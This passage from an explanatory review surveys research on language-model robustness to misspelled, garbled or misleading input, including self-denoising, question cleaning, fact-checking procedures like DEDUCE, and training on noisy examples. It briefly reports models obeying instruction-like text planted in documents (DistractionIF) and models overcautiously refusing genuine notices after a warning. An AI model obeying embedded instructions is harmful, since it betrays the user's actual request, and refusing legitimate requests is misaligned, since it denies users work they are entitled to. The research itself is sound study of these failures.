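The noise had lowered Mistral-7B's score by 4.0 points on average, so ChatGPT-3.5's corrections recovered about 70% of the loss. Llama-2's corrections did more harm than good. One question described an American firm moving a factory to Brazil and asked how this would affect the two countries' GDP. Llama-2's version kept the firm and the factory but left out the question about GDP.

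Mistral-7B's own corrections raised accuracy on garbled questions by 1.2 points but lowered it on clean ones by 3.8. Correcting every message would raise overall accuracy only if more than 76% of messages contained errors. If 10% did, which is close to the measured rate of misspelling in real queries, accuracy would fall by about 3.3 points. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones follow a request to correct text much more reliably. But the same calculation applies to any correction step, so a test of one should include clean questions.

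### Self-denoising

A service that sorts thousands of reviews may use the same instruction for all of them, so one error in it can affect every answer. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B and the older Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks, damaging the instructions but leaving the texts to be classified intact. An attack program chose the edits. Some changed letters ("Evaluane the sentiment" for "Evaluate the sentiment"), while others replaced whole words ("Estimating the emotion").

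In self-denoising, the model receives a few examples of damaged and repaired instructions and repairs the new one itself. An iterative version repeats the repair until the text stops changing, up to five times. Another method uses LoRA to fine-tune a model on 2,900 pairs of damaged and original text, and applies it in the same iterative way.

The researchers compared these methods with three alternatives. In ensembling, the model writes several repaired versions of the instruction, answers each one and takes a majority vote over the answers. Representation alignment trains the model so that a damaged instruction produces activations similar to those of the original. Perplexity smoothing replaces important words with others that make the whole instruction more probable according to a language model.

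The table shows the share of clean accuracy that the models lost with each method.

| Method | Letter edits (%) | Word replacements (%) | Average reduction in the loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 17.4 | – |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0 | 18.2 | −16.3 |
| Ensembling | 3.7 | 13.0 | 33.3 |
| Representation alignment | 5.3 | 11.3 | 33.8 |
| Self-denoising | 1.6 | 13.0 | 41.7 |
| Self-denoising, iterative | 1.5 | 12.5 | 44.3 |
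| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and iterative | 3.0 | 7.2 | 59.2 |

Prompting alone removed about four fifths of the loss from letter edits but only a quarter of the loss from word replacements. A letter edit such as "Evaluane" is obviously a mistake, but a word replacement such as "Estimating the emotion" consists of ordinary words, so little marks it as an error for the model to correct. Repeating the repair barely helped. Perplexity smoothing made the results worse, probably because the most likely wording isn't always the one the writer meant.

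Fine-tuning has the best average because it did much better on word replacements, though it did worse than the plain prompt on letter edits. The training pairs and the test instructions both drew on the PromptBench library, so the fine-tuned model may have learned what such instructions usually contain. Its advantage could be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of instructions.

### Correcting each question before answering it

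Every new question from a user needs cleaning, while a fixed instruction only needs it once. *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for cleaning questions, called RoP. GPT-4o makes damaged copies of some practice questions, then uses the originals and copies to write an instruction for correcting damaged questions. It also writes a second instruction for solving the corrected questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo uses this second instruction and some examples to answer the test questions.

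The next table gives average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems. With a plain prompt and no noise, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 84.3%.

| Noise | Plain prompt (%) | Step-by-step prompt (%) | RoP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Lookalike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Words out of order | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Homophones | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 |

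RoP beat an ordinary step-by-step prompt by less than 3 points on the four kinds of garbling noise. Its large advantage was on irrelevant sentences, where the correction instruction was to remove details that didn't affect the answer. AntIF's instruction was to ignore such details while solving the problem. Removing them beforehand may work better, though the two studies used different models and problems.

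RoP also relied on a separate correction instruction for each kind of noise, so it had to be told in advance which kind to expect, which a real service wouldn't know. Part of the gain came from having GPT-4o write the instructions. On two arithmetic datasets and one of common-sense questions, RoP raised accuracy by an average of 6.3 points over the five kinds of noise, but by only 3.7 when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the instructions. On irrelevant sentences, the gain fell from 3.7 points to 0.7.

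Correcting the question before answering it worked better than doing both in one step. In six tests with misspellings or homophones, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 70.5% with a plain prompt and 69.2% when told to correct and answer the question together. Correcting the question first raised the average to 74.9% with the plain prompt and to 77.0% with the instruction to correct and answer.

*GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a benchmark of school mathematics problems containing noise that imitates real users' messages. Before solving a problem, the model refines it by filtering out irrelevant details and restructuring the key points. Prompting for this step improved results by 2 to 12%. Training the model to do it improved them by 4 to 13% with fine-tuning and by 3 to 25% with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The noise mainly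 affected open models, while closed ones were more robust.

A robust model has little to gain from correction. The reasoning model o3-mini answered 217 of 254 algebra questions correctly, and 215 when the questions contained misspellings. With RoP it got 214.

#### What the extra step costs

Mu and colleagues report that RoP used between 1.7 and 3 times as many tokens per question as a plain prompt. For misspelled questions, however, nearly half of RoP's tokens went to writing the two instructions, which a service would do only once. Without those tokens, RoP used about 795 per question, 27% more than the plain prompt's 628. By the same measure, RoP used almost twice as many tokens as the plain prompt for questions with homophones, but 5% fewer for questions with irrelevant sentences, because the shortened questions led to shorter answers.

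### Ordinary spelling software

Conventional spell-checkers can do some of this work. Mu and colleagues compared RoP with pyspellchecker, a free program that replaces each unknown word with the most common dictionary word within two edits, without considering context. In six tests with misspellings or lookalike characters, the program raised accuracy by 3 points on average and RoP raised it by about 8. In one of the six, the program lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%, presumably by choosing wrong words. RoP's correction step alone reached 94.7% on those questions, so context helps. Still, the program needs very little computation and achieved more than a third of RoP's gain.

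Yu and colleagues used the spelling and grammar checker LanguageTool more cautiously on their French questions, accepting only suggestions that fitted their rules for restoring an apostrophe, an accent or a mistyped letter. On the heavily garbled questions, this raised the accuracy of all six models by 0.2 to 0.9 points. The noise had lowered each model's accuracy by less than 2 points, so these gains recovered about 45% of the loss on average. With light noise, five models gained slightly and one lost 0.1 points.

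Restoring the text doesn't make a model's confidence more trustworthy, so the researchers also adjusted the probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the model's score for each option by a fixed number *T* before converting the scores into probabilities:

probability of option *i* = exp(*sᵢ* / *T*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ* / *T*)

If a model gives two options probabilities of 90% and 10%, a *T* of 2 changes these to 75% and 25%. The options stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

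Yu and colleagues chose each model's *T* using clean questions, and it also improved the probabilities on garbled ones. For Gemma-3-27B under heavy noise, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 16.6 points to 3.1. But before the adjustment, the gap was 16.4 points even on clean questions, so the adjustment mostly fixed overconfidence that noise hadn't caused. Combining the adjustment with restoration gave the best Brier score and negative log-likelihood for every model at both noise levels.

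### Voting among several runs

Because answers vary from run to run, a majority vote might cancel out the errors that noise causes. Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, using six open models and four sets of mathematics questions. They collected 25 answers to each question and compared votes among groups of different sizes. The most harmful noise replaced words with misspellings found in Wikipedia's edit histories.

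| Runs in the vote | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with Wikipedia misspellings (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8 | 60.6 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 76.0 | 67.4 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 8.7 |

Voting made the answers more accurate but no more robust, because it helped just as much on clean questions as on misspelled ones. A vote among ten runs on misspelled questions did slightly better than one run on clean questions, but took ten times the computation. Most of the improvement came from the first five runs.

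A majority vote across runs removes occasional errors, but it reinforces an error that most runs share. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the rest. A vote among five independent runs is right 68% of the time. If misspellings reduce the success rate of each run to 40%, the vote is right only 32% of the time. Voting therefore widens the gap between the clean and misspelled versions from 20 percentage points to 37.

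Some of the misspellings also changed the meaning of the questions. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the other nine at $2 each, which makes $18. In the noisy version, "She eats" became "The eats" and "with four" became "Width four". The model treated the three eggs as food for the ducks and the four as a number of muffins, so it calculated that Janet sold 13 eggs for $26. Any further runs would start from the same misspelled question.

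### Checking the facts in a request

Correcting the spelling of a false premise leaves it false. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, propose a longer procedure called DEDUCE for requests with factual errors. If a user asks for the key features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", it works as follows:

1. The model splits the request into separate claims, including that the car launched in 2008. It judges whether each claim is true and whether any two contradict each other, then summarises the errors.
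2. It drafts a plan for the reply. In a second role, it criticises the plan for missed errors, unjustified corrections and anything that might prevent a reliable answer. If the two roles disagree, a third one settles the matter.
3. It follows the plan, pointing out the error, giving the correct date with a reason, and answering the question about the car that reached customers in 2012.

The model relies on its own knowledge throughout, so the procedure can't reveal an error that the model doesn't know about.

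The researchers tested DEDUCE on MisFactQA, their own set of questions containing false premises, contradictions or several errors at once. Another model, o3-mini, scored each reply from 1 to 5. The misleading rate is the share of replies that scored 1 or 2 because they accepted the false claim, or ignored it and answered wrongly. The correction rate is the share that scored 4 or 5 for identifying most or all of the errors. The table compares a plain prompt with two versions of DEDUCE, a series of prompts and a fine-tuned model.

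| Model | Misled, plain (%) | Misled, prompts (%) | Misled, tuned (%) | Corrected, plain (%) | Corrected, prompts (%) | Corrected, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.5 | 18.2 | 21.5 | 43.5 | 70.6 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 36.2 | 79.4 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.9 | 20.1 | 26.6 | 26.2 | 64.4 | 67.2 |

The series of prompts also sharply raised the share of correct answers, from 30.2% to 70.0% for Llama, from 39.0% to 61.2% for Qwen and from 24.2% to 57.8% for Gemma. A simpler prompt with a few worked examples produced most of this gain for Llama, raising its share to 64.0%, but it raised Qwen's only to 49.4% and Gemma's to 36.2%.

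Planning the reply mattered more than checking the claims one by one. Removing the plan cut Llama's accuracy from 70.0% to 44.8%, while removing the summary of errors cut it only to 65.6%. The model must therefore have found most of the errors while planning.

A reminder that the question might contain factual errors was much less reliable. In a separate test on questions with one false premise, it raised Llama's accuracy from 11.6% to 43.0% but left Qwen2.5-7B at about 12% and Gemma at about 1%. It did not noticeably harm performance on correct questions.

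MisFactQA contains only faulty questions, so these scores don't measure how often DEDUCE objects to a true premise. DEDUCE also did well on FalseQA, an older dataset whose test set includes 213 sound questions out of 900, but the main results don't show those separately. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused to act on many genuine notices after a general warning, so a developer would need to check for a similar effect with DEDUCE.

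#### The tuned version and its cost

For a faulty question, the series of prompts has at least six steps: extracting the claims, checking them, summarising the errors, drafting a plan, reviewing it and writing the reply. The tuned version takes far fewer. The researchers trained it with LoRA on outputs from the prompted version, keeping only examples with full marks. GPT-4o generated the detection examples, and Qwen2.5-14B generated the plans and replies. Some of the training questions came from MisFactQA, so the tuned models had already been trained on similar questions.

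The published token counts cover only the tuned version of DEDUCE. On MisFactQA, it raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 65.1% to 82.9%, while the average output grew from 28 tokens to 90. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 69.9% to 84.6%, and its average output grew from 25 tokens to 101. Step-by-step prompting produced longer output than DEDUCE with both models and hardly changed their accuracy. For DeepSeek-V3, including a few worked examples in the prompt gave almost the same accuracy as DEDUCE, 83.8%, but used about 154 tokens.

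### When a correction changes what the user meant

The misspelled medicine-dose question "A pateint takes one 250 mg tablt four tmies a day" has only one sensible correction, so cleaning it is safe. But if the user types "25 mg" by mistake, a cautious cleaner will leave the number unchanged.

A more aggressive cleaner might change 25 to 250 to match the usual 250 mg tablet. That would help a user who mistyped, but someone who takes 25 mg tablets would get a figure ten times too high. If the service displays only the answer, the user may never learn that the question was changed. Models sometimes make this kind of repair themselves, as when fact-checking models treated a minus sign as a typing mistake.

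A simple program can reduce the risk by comparing the numbers before and after cleaning and rejecting any version in which they differ. A stricter program could do the same for names, dates and words such as "not". These checks catch wrong numbers that the cleaner introduces, but not ones that the user typed.

DEDUCE's consistency check may not catch a wrong number either. If a teacher's message gives 8 boxes, 12 pencils in each and 72 pencils in all, the claims conflict only when all three are taken together. A check that compares claims in pairs would therefore miss the error unless it treated "8 boxes of 12" as a single claim.

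Sometimes the user wants the errors left in. A teacher may ask a model to find the misspellings in a pupil's sentence, and a programmer may ask why a misspelled variable name causes a crash. Cleaning these prompts removes the errors the user is asking about.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests models on instructions that go against the habits they learn in training. One of its eight categories covers deliberate flaws in text, and another covers faulty questions that need correcting. The table shows scores on the English versions of these two categories, which have 43 and 45 questions.

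| Model | Deliberate flaws (%) | Faulty questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 83.7 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.2 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 56.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 35.7 | 34.8 |

These models are all from 2025, and with so few questions, small differences mean little. But doing well on deliberate flaws clearly doesn't guarantee doing well on faulty questions. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B did 21 points better than the standard version on deliberate flaws and 29 points worse on faulty questions, so developers need to test for both.

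A separate cleaner can remove deliberate flaws that the model would have handled well. A safer design would give the model both the original text and the corrected version, so that it could still answer the teacher's question about the misspellings.

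## Training models on noisy examples

A developer who has a model's weights can train it on noisy examples instead of cleaning the input or rewording the prompt. This can teach the model to correct its input, as in DEDUCE's tuned version and the instruction repairs of Agrawal and colleagues, or to answer well without correcting it. Luo and colleagues took the second approach, fine-tuning Mistral-7B on AntIF's interference, and raised its accuracy on noisy questions by 17%.

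A model fine-tuned on noisy examples may improve on noisy questions partly because it has practised on similar questions. A fair test therefore needs a second copy of the model, fine-tuned in the same way on clean versions of the examples. Suppose a model scores 60% on noisy questions before training and 70% after training on noisy examples. If the copy trained on clean examples scores 68% on the same noisy questions, the noise in the training data accounts for only 2 of the 10 points gained.

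### Damaged instructions with the original responses

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) included this control in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*. They instruction-tuned four base models, which had been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. They tuned each model with LoRA or a memory-saving version of it, using 122,806 instructions and responses from three public collections.

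A program damaged the instructions in six ways. The table shows what each could do to "Summarise the following report in two short sentences".

| Damage | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Delete common function words | Summarise following report two short sentences |
| Shuffle a quarter of the words | Summarise the two report in following short sentences |
| Delete a quarter of the words | Summarise the report in two sentences |
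| Replace a quarter with a language model's guesses | Summarise the following text in two long sentences |
| Insert a quarter more words, also guesses | Summarise the following annual report in just two short sentences |
| Misspell a quarter of the words | Summarise the folowing report in two shrot sentences |

The program did not change the responses or any material the instruction applied to, such as the report. Alajrami and colleagues made five training sets, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the instructions damaged, and trained a copy of each model on each set, with the 0% copy as the control.

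The next table shows accuracy on two benchmarks when all the test instructions were damaged too. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | MMLU: base model (%) | MMLU: clean training (%) | MMLU: damaged training (%) | BBH: base model (%) | BBH: clean training (%) | BBH: damaged training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
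| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Training on fully damaged data raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 points on MMLU and 1 point on BBH compared with clean training. The models remained sensitive to damage, including Llama-3.1-70B, which had the largest MMLU gain. Its MMLU accuracy still fell by 5.8 points when the test instructions were damaged, compared with 6.7 after clean training.

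The largest gain over clean training was 3.2 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on BBH. However, clean training had lowered that model's score from 54.9% to 50.6%. Training on damaged examples prevented most of this loss, but the base model still scored highest.

Models trained on damaged instructions sometimes also scored higher on clean tests, but the damage probably didn't cause the difference. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.0% on clean BBH after training on clean instructions, and 66.0%, 62.7%, 62.9% and 66.2% after training with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the instructions damaged. If the damage had helped, the gain would be unlikely to disappear at 50% and 75% and return at 100%.

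#### A puzzle in the arithmetic scores

On GSM8K, the base Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.9% on the clean problems, 12.5% when a quarter of them were damaged, and 42.7% when all were damaged. More damage can't have made the test easier, and the intact three quarters alone should have brought the second score to about 60%. The figures would make sense if the scoring program counted correct answers only on damaged problems but divided by the total number of problems. The model would then have solved about half of the damaged quarter. The other three models show the same pattern.

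The fully damaged test would not have this fault, and training on damaged examples had no clear effect on its scores. Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 55.0% to 55.9% and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 28.1% to 27.8%, but scores typically varied by 1 or 2 points between runs. The base Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.5%, higher than either tuned copy. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that incomplete instructions are especially harmful to small models in mathematics, where each step depends on the one before.

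#### Why damage might help

Alajrami and colleagues explain the gains as regularisation, which means discouraging a model from fitting its training examples too exactly. They cite a 1995 result by Bishop that random noise in a model's inputs has this effect. A model with a single number as its input shows why. Suppose its output misses the right value by *e* and changes by *s* when the input changes by 1. If training shifts the input up by σ half of the time and down by σ the other half, the average squared error is

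½(*e* + *s*σ)² + ½(*e* − *s*σ)² = *e*² + *s*²σ²

The noise adds *s*²σ², which is smallest when small changes in the input barely change the output. Training therefore lowers *s* unless a larger *s* would reduce *e*² by more than it increases *s*²σ².

The same idea applies to instructions. If a phrase keeps changing during training, a model that relies on its exact wording will often fail, so it has to use the other words or the accompanying text. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on instructions whose words were in completely random order. It scored 62.3% on clean BBH, against 60.9% for a copy trained on the intact instructions, so the scrambling did no visible harm. The model could presumably infer many of the tasks from the accompanying text.

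Regularisation would also explain why the gains are so small. It helps most when a model is trained repeatedly on a few examples, and these models were trained on more than 120,000 examples, once each.

The Llama-3.1-70B copy trained on fully damaged instructions was insensitive to wording only up to a point. When asked which sentence has the correct adjective order, it coped with misspellings and missing function words, but it chose the wrong option when "following" replaced "correct" and again when "sentence" and "order" were missing. Its training did not enable it to recover these lost words.

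### Adjusting the training to the damage

Replacing a quarter of the words can leave one instruction clear and ruin another. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing NLU in Large Language Models Using Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning*, measure how far the noise distorts the instructions and set the strength of the training accordingly. Their method, ANIT, has three steps:

1. A program damages the instructions by truncating them, by shuffling, inserting or replacing words, by padding them with irrelevant text, or by making them confusing.
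2. It measures the distortion. One version counts the fewest word edits that would restore the original, scaled from 0 to 1. The other uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracts the similarity of the two texts from 1. The average over the dataset is β.
3. During training, it adds a small disturbance δ to the numbers that represent the input's tokens. The disturbance starts at random, with a size proportional to 1 − β, and then moves in the direction that most increases the model's error, up to a fixed limit.

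The model learns to reduce its error both with and without the disturbance:

total loss = loss(noisy input) + λ × loss(noisy input + δ)

λ sets the weight of the second part. δ starts smaller when β is larger, so badly distorted instructions get a smaller added disturbance.

Counting edits is a crude way to measure distortion. In the instruction "give the correct answer", changing "correct" to "right" and changing it to "forty" each count as one edit. Embeddings should distinguish the two. But with either measure, β is an average over the whole dataset, so the method adapts to how noisy the dataset is overall and not to how noisy each instruction is.

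Bai and colleagues tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on eight datasets, for tasks such as finding names in a text or judging sentiment. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ANIT raised F1 scores by an average of 1.3 points with edit counts and 1.5 with embeddings. These averages use only the most successful of the six kinds of noise for each model and dataset, so they overstate the method's benefit, because the best of six attempts will often beat a single baseline by luck.

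The scores also come from standard tests, so they show that ANIT makes models somewhat better at these tasks but don't measure how well the models handle a user's mistakes. The main results don't include a model trained on the noisy instructions without the added disturbance, so it is unclear how much the instructions and the disturbance each contribute.

### Noisy questions and wrong answers

"Noisy training data" can also mean data with wrong answers. Pairing the misspelled question about 250 mg tablets with the right answer, 1,000 mg, teaches a model to ignore misspellings, whereas pairing the correctly spelled question with the wrong answer, 750 mg, teaches it bad arithmetic.

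*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the two directly. It fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on clean data and on data in which 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples had wrong answers, typing errors or grammar mistakes. The typing errors affected about one word in ten. All the tests used clean input. The table shows the results with 40% of the training examples corrupted, measured by accuracy for judging the sentiment of reviews and by F1 for answering questions about a passage.

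| Task and model | Clean training | Wrong answers | Typing errors | Grammar mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |

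Wrong answers lowered every score in the table, by up to 37 points. Errors in the questions mostly raised or lowered scores by less than 3 points. The exception is GPT-2, which gained more than 8 points from typing errors. That gain is probably a fluke, because its score had fallen slightly when 30% of the examples were misspelled. Wrong answers also did the most harm on a third task, translation from English to French.

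Typing errors improved performance in only 12 of 27 comparisons across all tasks, models and noise levels, although the study suggests that they mostly helped. A safer conclusion is that training on misspelled questions with correct answers does little harm. Tests on clean input can't show whether such training protects a model against misspelled questions.

A program can also make an answer wrong by accident, for example by changing "two short sentences" to "two long sentences" in the prompt while keeping a short summary as the response. Training on such examples rewards the model for ignoring what the user wrote, so when noise changes what a prompt asks for, the example needs a new answer, in training as in testing.

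### Rewarding good answers instead of supplying them

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written responses, while reinforcement learning has the model write its own and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Two studies have used reinforcement learning to help models cope with text added to their input. Both used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

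#### Leftover instructions in a document

In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied added noise that resembles an instruction. In their benchmark, DistractionIF, a user might ask a model to translate meeting notes that contain the remark "Output as JSON". The model should translate the remark instead of obeying it, because it is part of the text. Each document contains three such distractions, and a response passes only if it does the task, keeps the right format and obeys none of the distractions.

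Among Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed most often, averaging 66.0%, while the 235-billion-parameter model averaged 37.6%. Larger models seem more likely to treat any phrase that could be an instruction as one. The trend is specific to this family and setting, as leading commercial models generally did better, though none was fully reliable.

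Su and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They divided the perplexity of a distracted response by that of a correct one. The ratio fell from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter model, so the distracted response was less improbable, relative to the correct one, for the larger model. However, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote all the distracted responses. Larger models in the same family might assign its writing a higher probability regardless of content, so distracted responses from another family would make the comparison more convincing.

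They then trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 new examples in which the request and the document were in the same message. The reward was the share of five criteria that a response met.

| Position of the request | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same message as the document | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| Message after the document | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| Developer's standing instructions | 60.0 | 75.5 |

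The largest gain, 15.5 points, came in an arrangement that the training had not included. Scores on two general tests of instruction following rose by less than a point. The results don't include a copy trained on documents without distractions, so some of the improvement may come from practice at translating, summarising and formatting. The same generator also produced both the training and test examples, using the same list of about 40 kinds of distraction. Su and colleagues trained only the 8-billion-parameter model, so we don't know whether the method would help the larger ones, where it is needed more.

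The training could also teach a model to ignore every instruction inside a document, even those the user wants it to follow, as when someone pastes an email and writes "do what she asks". DistractionIF never requires a model to follow such instructions, so a model that ignored them all could still get full marks.

#### Rewarding the right source

Lee and colleagues, who found that similar-looking passages made reasoning models perform much worse, built a training set called NoisyInstruct. Each example has a question and an answer, and may also have a distractor, a hint, or both. They trained three models on it in three ways: by imitation, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and by reinforcement learning that added a second reward. To receive it, the model had to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and a judge model compared this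 text with the correct source.

The table gives the plain average of the scores on 11 tasks with hard negatives.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Answer reward | Answer and source rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Imitation training lowered both Qwen models' scores, by 9 and 17 points. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites existing skills. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, which probably disturbs its existing abilities less.

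The source reward added about 2 or 3 points for each model. An improvement makes sense, since a reward for the answer alone also goes to a model that guessed or remembered it. The paper reports much larger relative gains, such as 306% for the DeepSeek model, but these again depend on the harmonic mean. The DeepSeek gain is 58% by the plain average. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the paper reports a 55% gain, but the harmonic mean calculated from the paper's 11 scores rises by only about 25%.

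These experiments use the untrained model as the baseline. Lee and colleagues report that the source reward also improved performance on clean input, so part of the gain must be general. Repeating the training without distractors would show how large that part is and whether imitation failed because of the noise or the written answers.

### Choosing examples by a model's activations

Noisy examples may not all be equally useful for training. Suresh and colleagues used their sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as combinations of features, to pick out the ones a model finds most unfamiliar. Their "energy score" adds two quantities:

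energy = reconstruction error / *s* + Σ *zᵢ* log((1 − *pᵢ*) / *pᵢ*)

The first is the error in the autoencoder's description of the activations, divided by its typical size *s*. The second adds up the active features, where *zᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *pᵢ* is how often it was active in ordinary text. Rare features raise the score most. With natural logarithms, a feature active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6, and one active half the time has a weight of 0.

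Suresh and colleagues tried this on a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that they had trained on correctly spelled children's stories. They sorted misspelled stories by energy into ten equal groups and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. Copies trained on stories above the 70th percentile of energy ended with a prediction error more than 3% lower than the copy trained on the lowest group, and reached that copy's error in two thirds of the steps. Selecting stories by energy also yielded better training examples than selecting them by either of two established measures of unfamiliarity.

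The comparison is fair because every copy trained on the same amount of misspelled text. But a 3% lower error in predicting children's stories is a small gain, and the model is thousands of times smaller than the models people use. In some other layers, examples with middling scores worked best, so the rule "train on the strangest text" may not generalize.

A related method did work on Llama-3.1-8B. Suresh and colleagues trained the model with LoRA so that passages containing speech-recognition errors activated features more like those of clean passages. The share of questions it answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on passages with errors and from 60.0% to 67.9% on clean ones. The gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 points, so most of the benefit was a general improvement at the task.

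### Does one kind of noise protect against another?

Users make more kinds of mistakes than any training set can include, so it matters whether training on one kind also protects a model against others. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, tested this with RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text instead of writing it. The model had to decide whether a table supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers changed the statements in five ways and updated the correct verdicts where needed. They started with a model already trained on clean statements, then trained copies of it on 500 more examples of each change.

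| Extra training | Misspelled (%) | Negated (%) | New number (%) | New place (%) | Paraphrased (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 72.7 |
| Misspellings | 59.2 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 75.3 |
| Negations | 52.8 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 66.9 |
| Numbers | 47.3 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 57.6 | 62.1 |
| Places | 47.4 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
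| Paraphrases | 58.3 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 73.6 |
| All five kinds | 57.0 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 72.6 |

Training on statements with changed numbers improved accuracy on changed places almost as much as training on changed places did, but it lowered accuracy by 10 points on misspelled statements and by nearly 11 on clean ones. A changed number or place often makes a statement false, so the model may have learned to answer "contradicted" more often. That would raise accuracy on statements with changed numbers or places but lower it on those whose meaning stays the same. Qwen3-8B developed a similarly narrow skill when Aarnes and Setty trained it on claims with altered figures.

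Mixing the five kinds avoided most of this harm. The mixed copy had five times as many examples, but that only partly explains its success. With 100 examples of each kind, 500 in all, mixed training still raised average accuracy on the five changes by 5.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the best single kind. Training on one kind after another worked less well, because the model tended to forget the earlier ones.

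Gupta and colleagues also put examples into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it. Clean worked examples raised its average accuracy over the five changes from 57.6% to 64.2%, and misspelled examples raised it to 67.1%. About two thirds of the gain from the misspelled examples therefore had nothing to do with the misspellings, so prompting experiments need a clean control too.

Newer evidence also favours training on a mixture of noise types. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on noisy data, models fine-tuned on clean data and models without fine-tuning, and finds that robustness falls in that order. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore provides some of the protection, and adding noise provides more. In several models, training on letter-level errors also improved robustness to other kinds of noise, though not consistently.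 Mixing changes to letters, words and sentences gave the most consistent results.

The protection from training on noisy examples can also carry over to a new subject. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026), a model trained to summarise news robustly also did better on altered prompts for biomedical papers than models trained with competing methods. Carrying over to a new subject is easier than going from misspellings to wrong numbers, because the right response to the noise stays the same. A model that has learned to ignore a misspelling must still learn not to ignore a changed dose, so the training data needs examples of both, each with its own correct answer.
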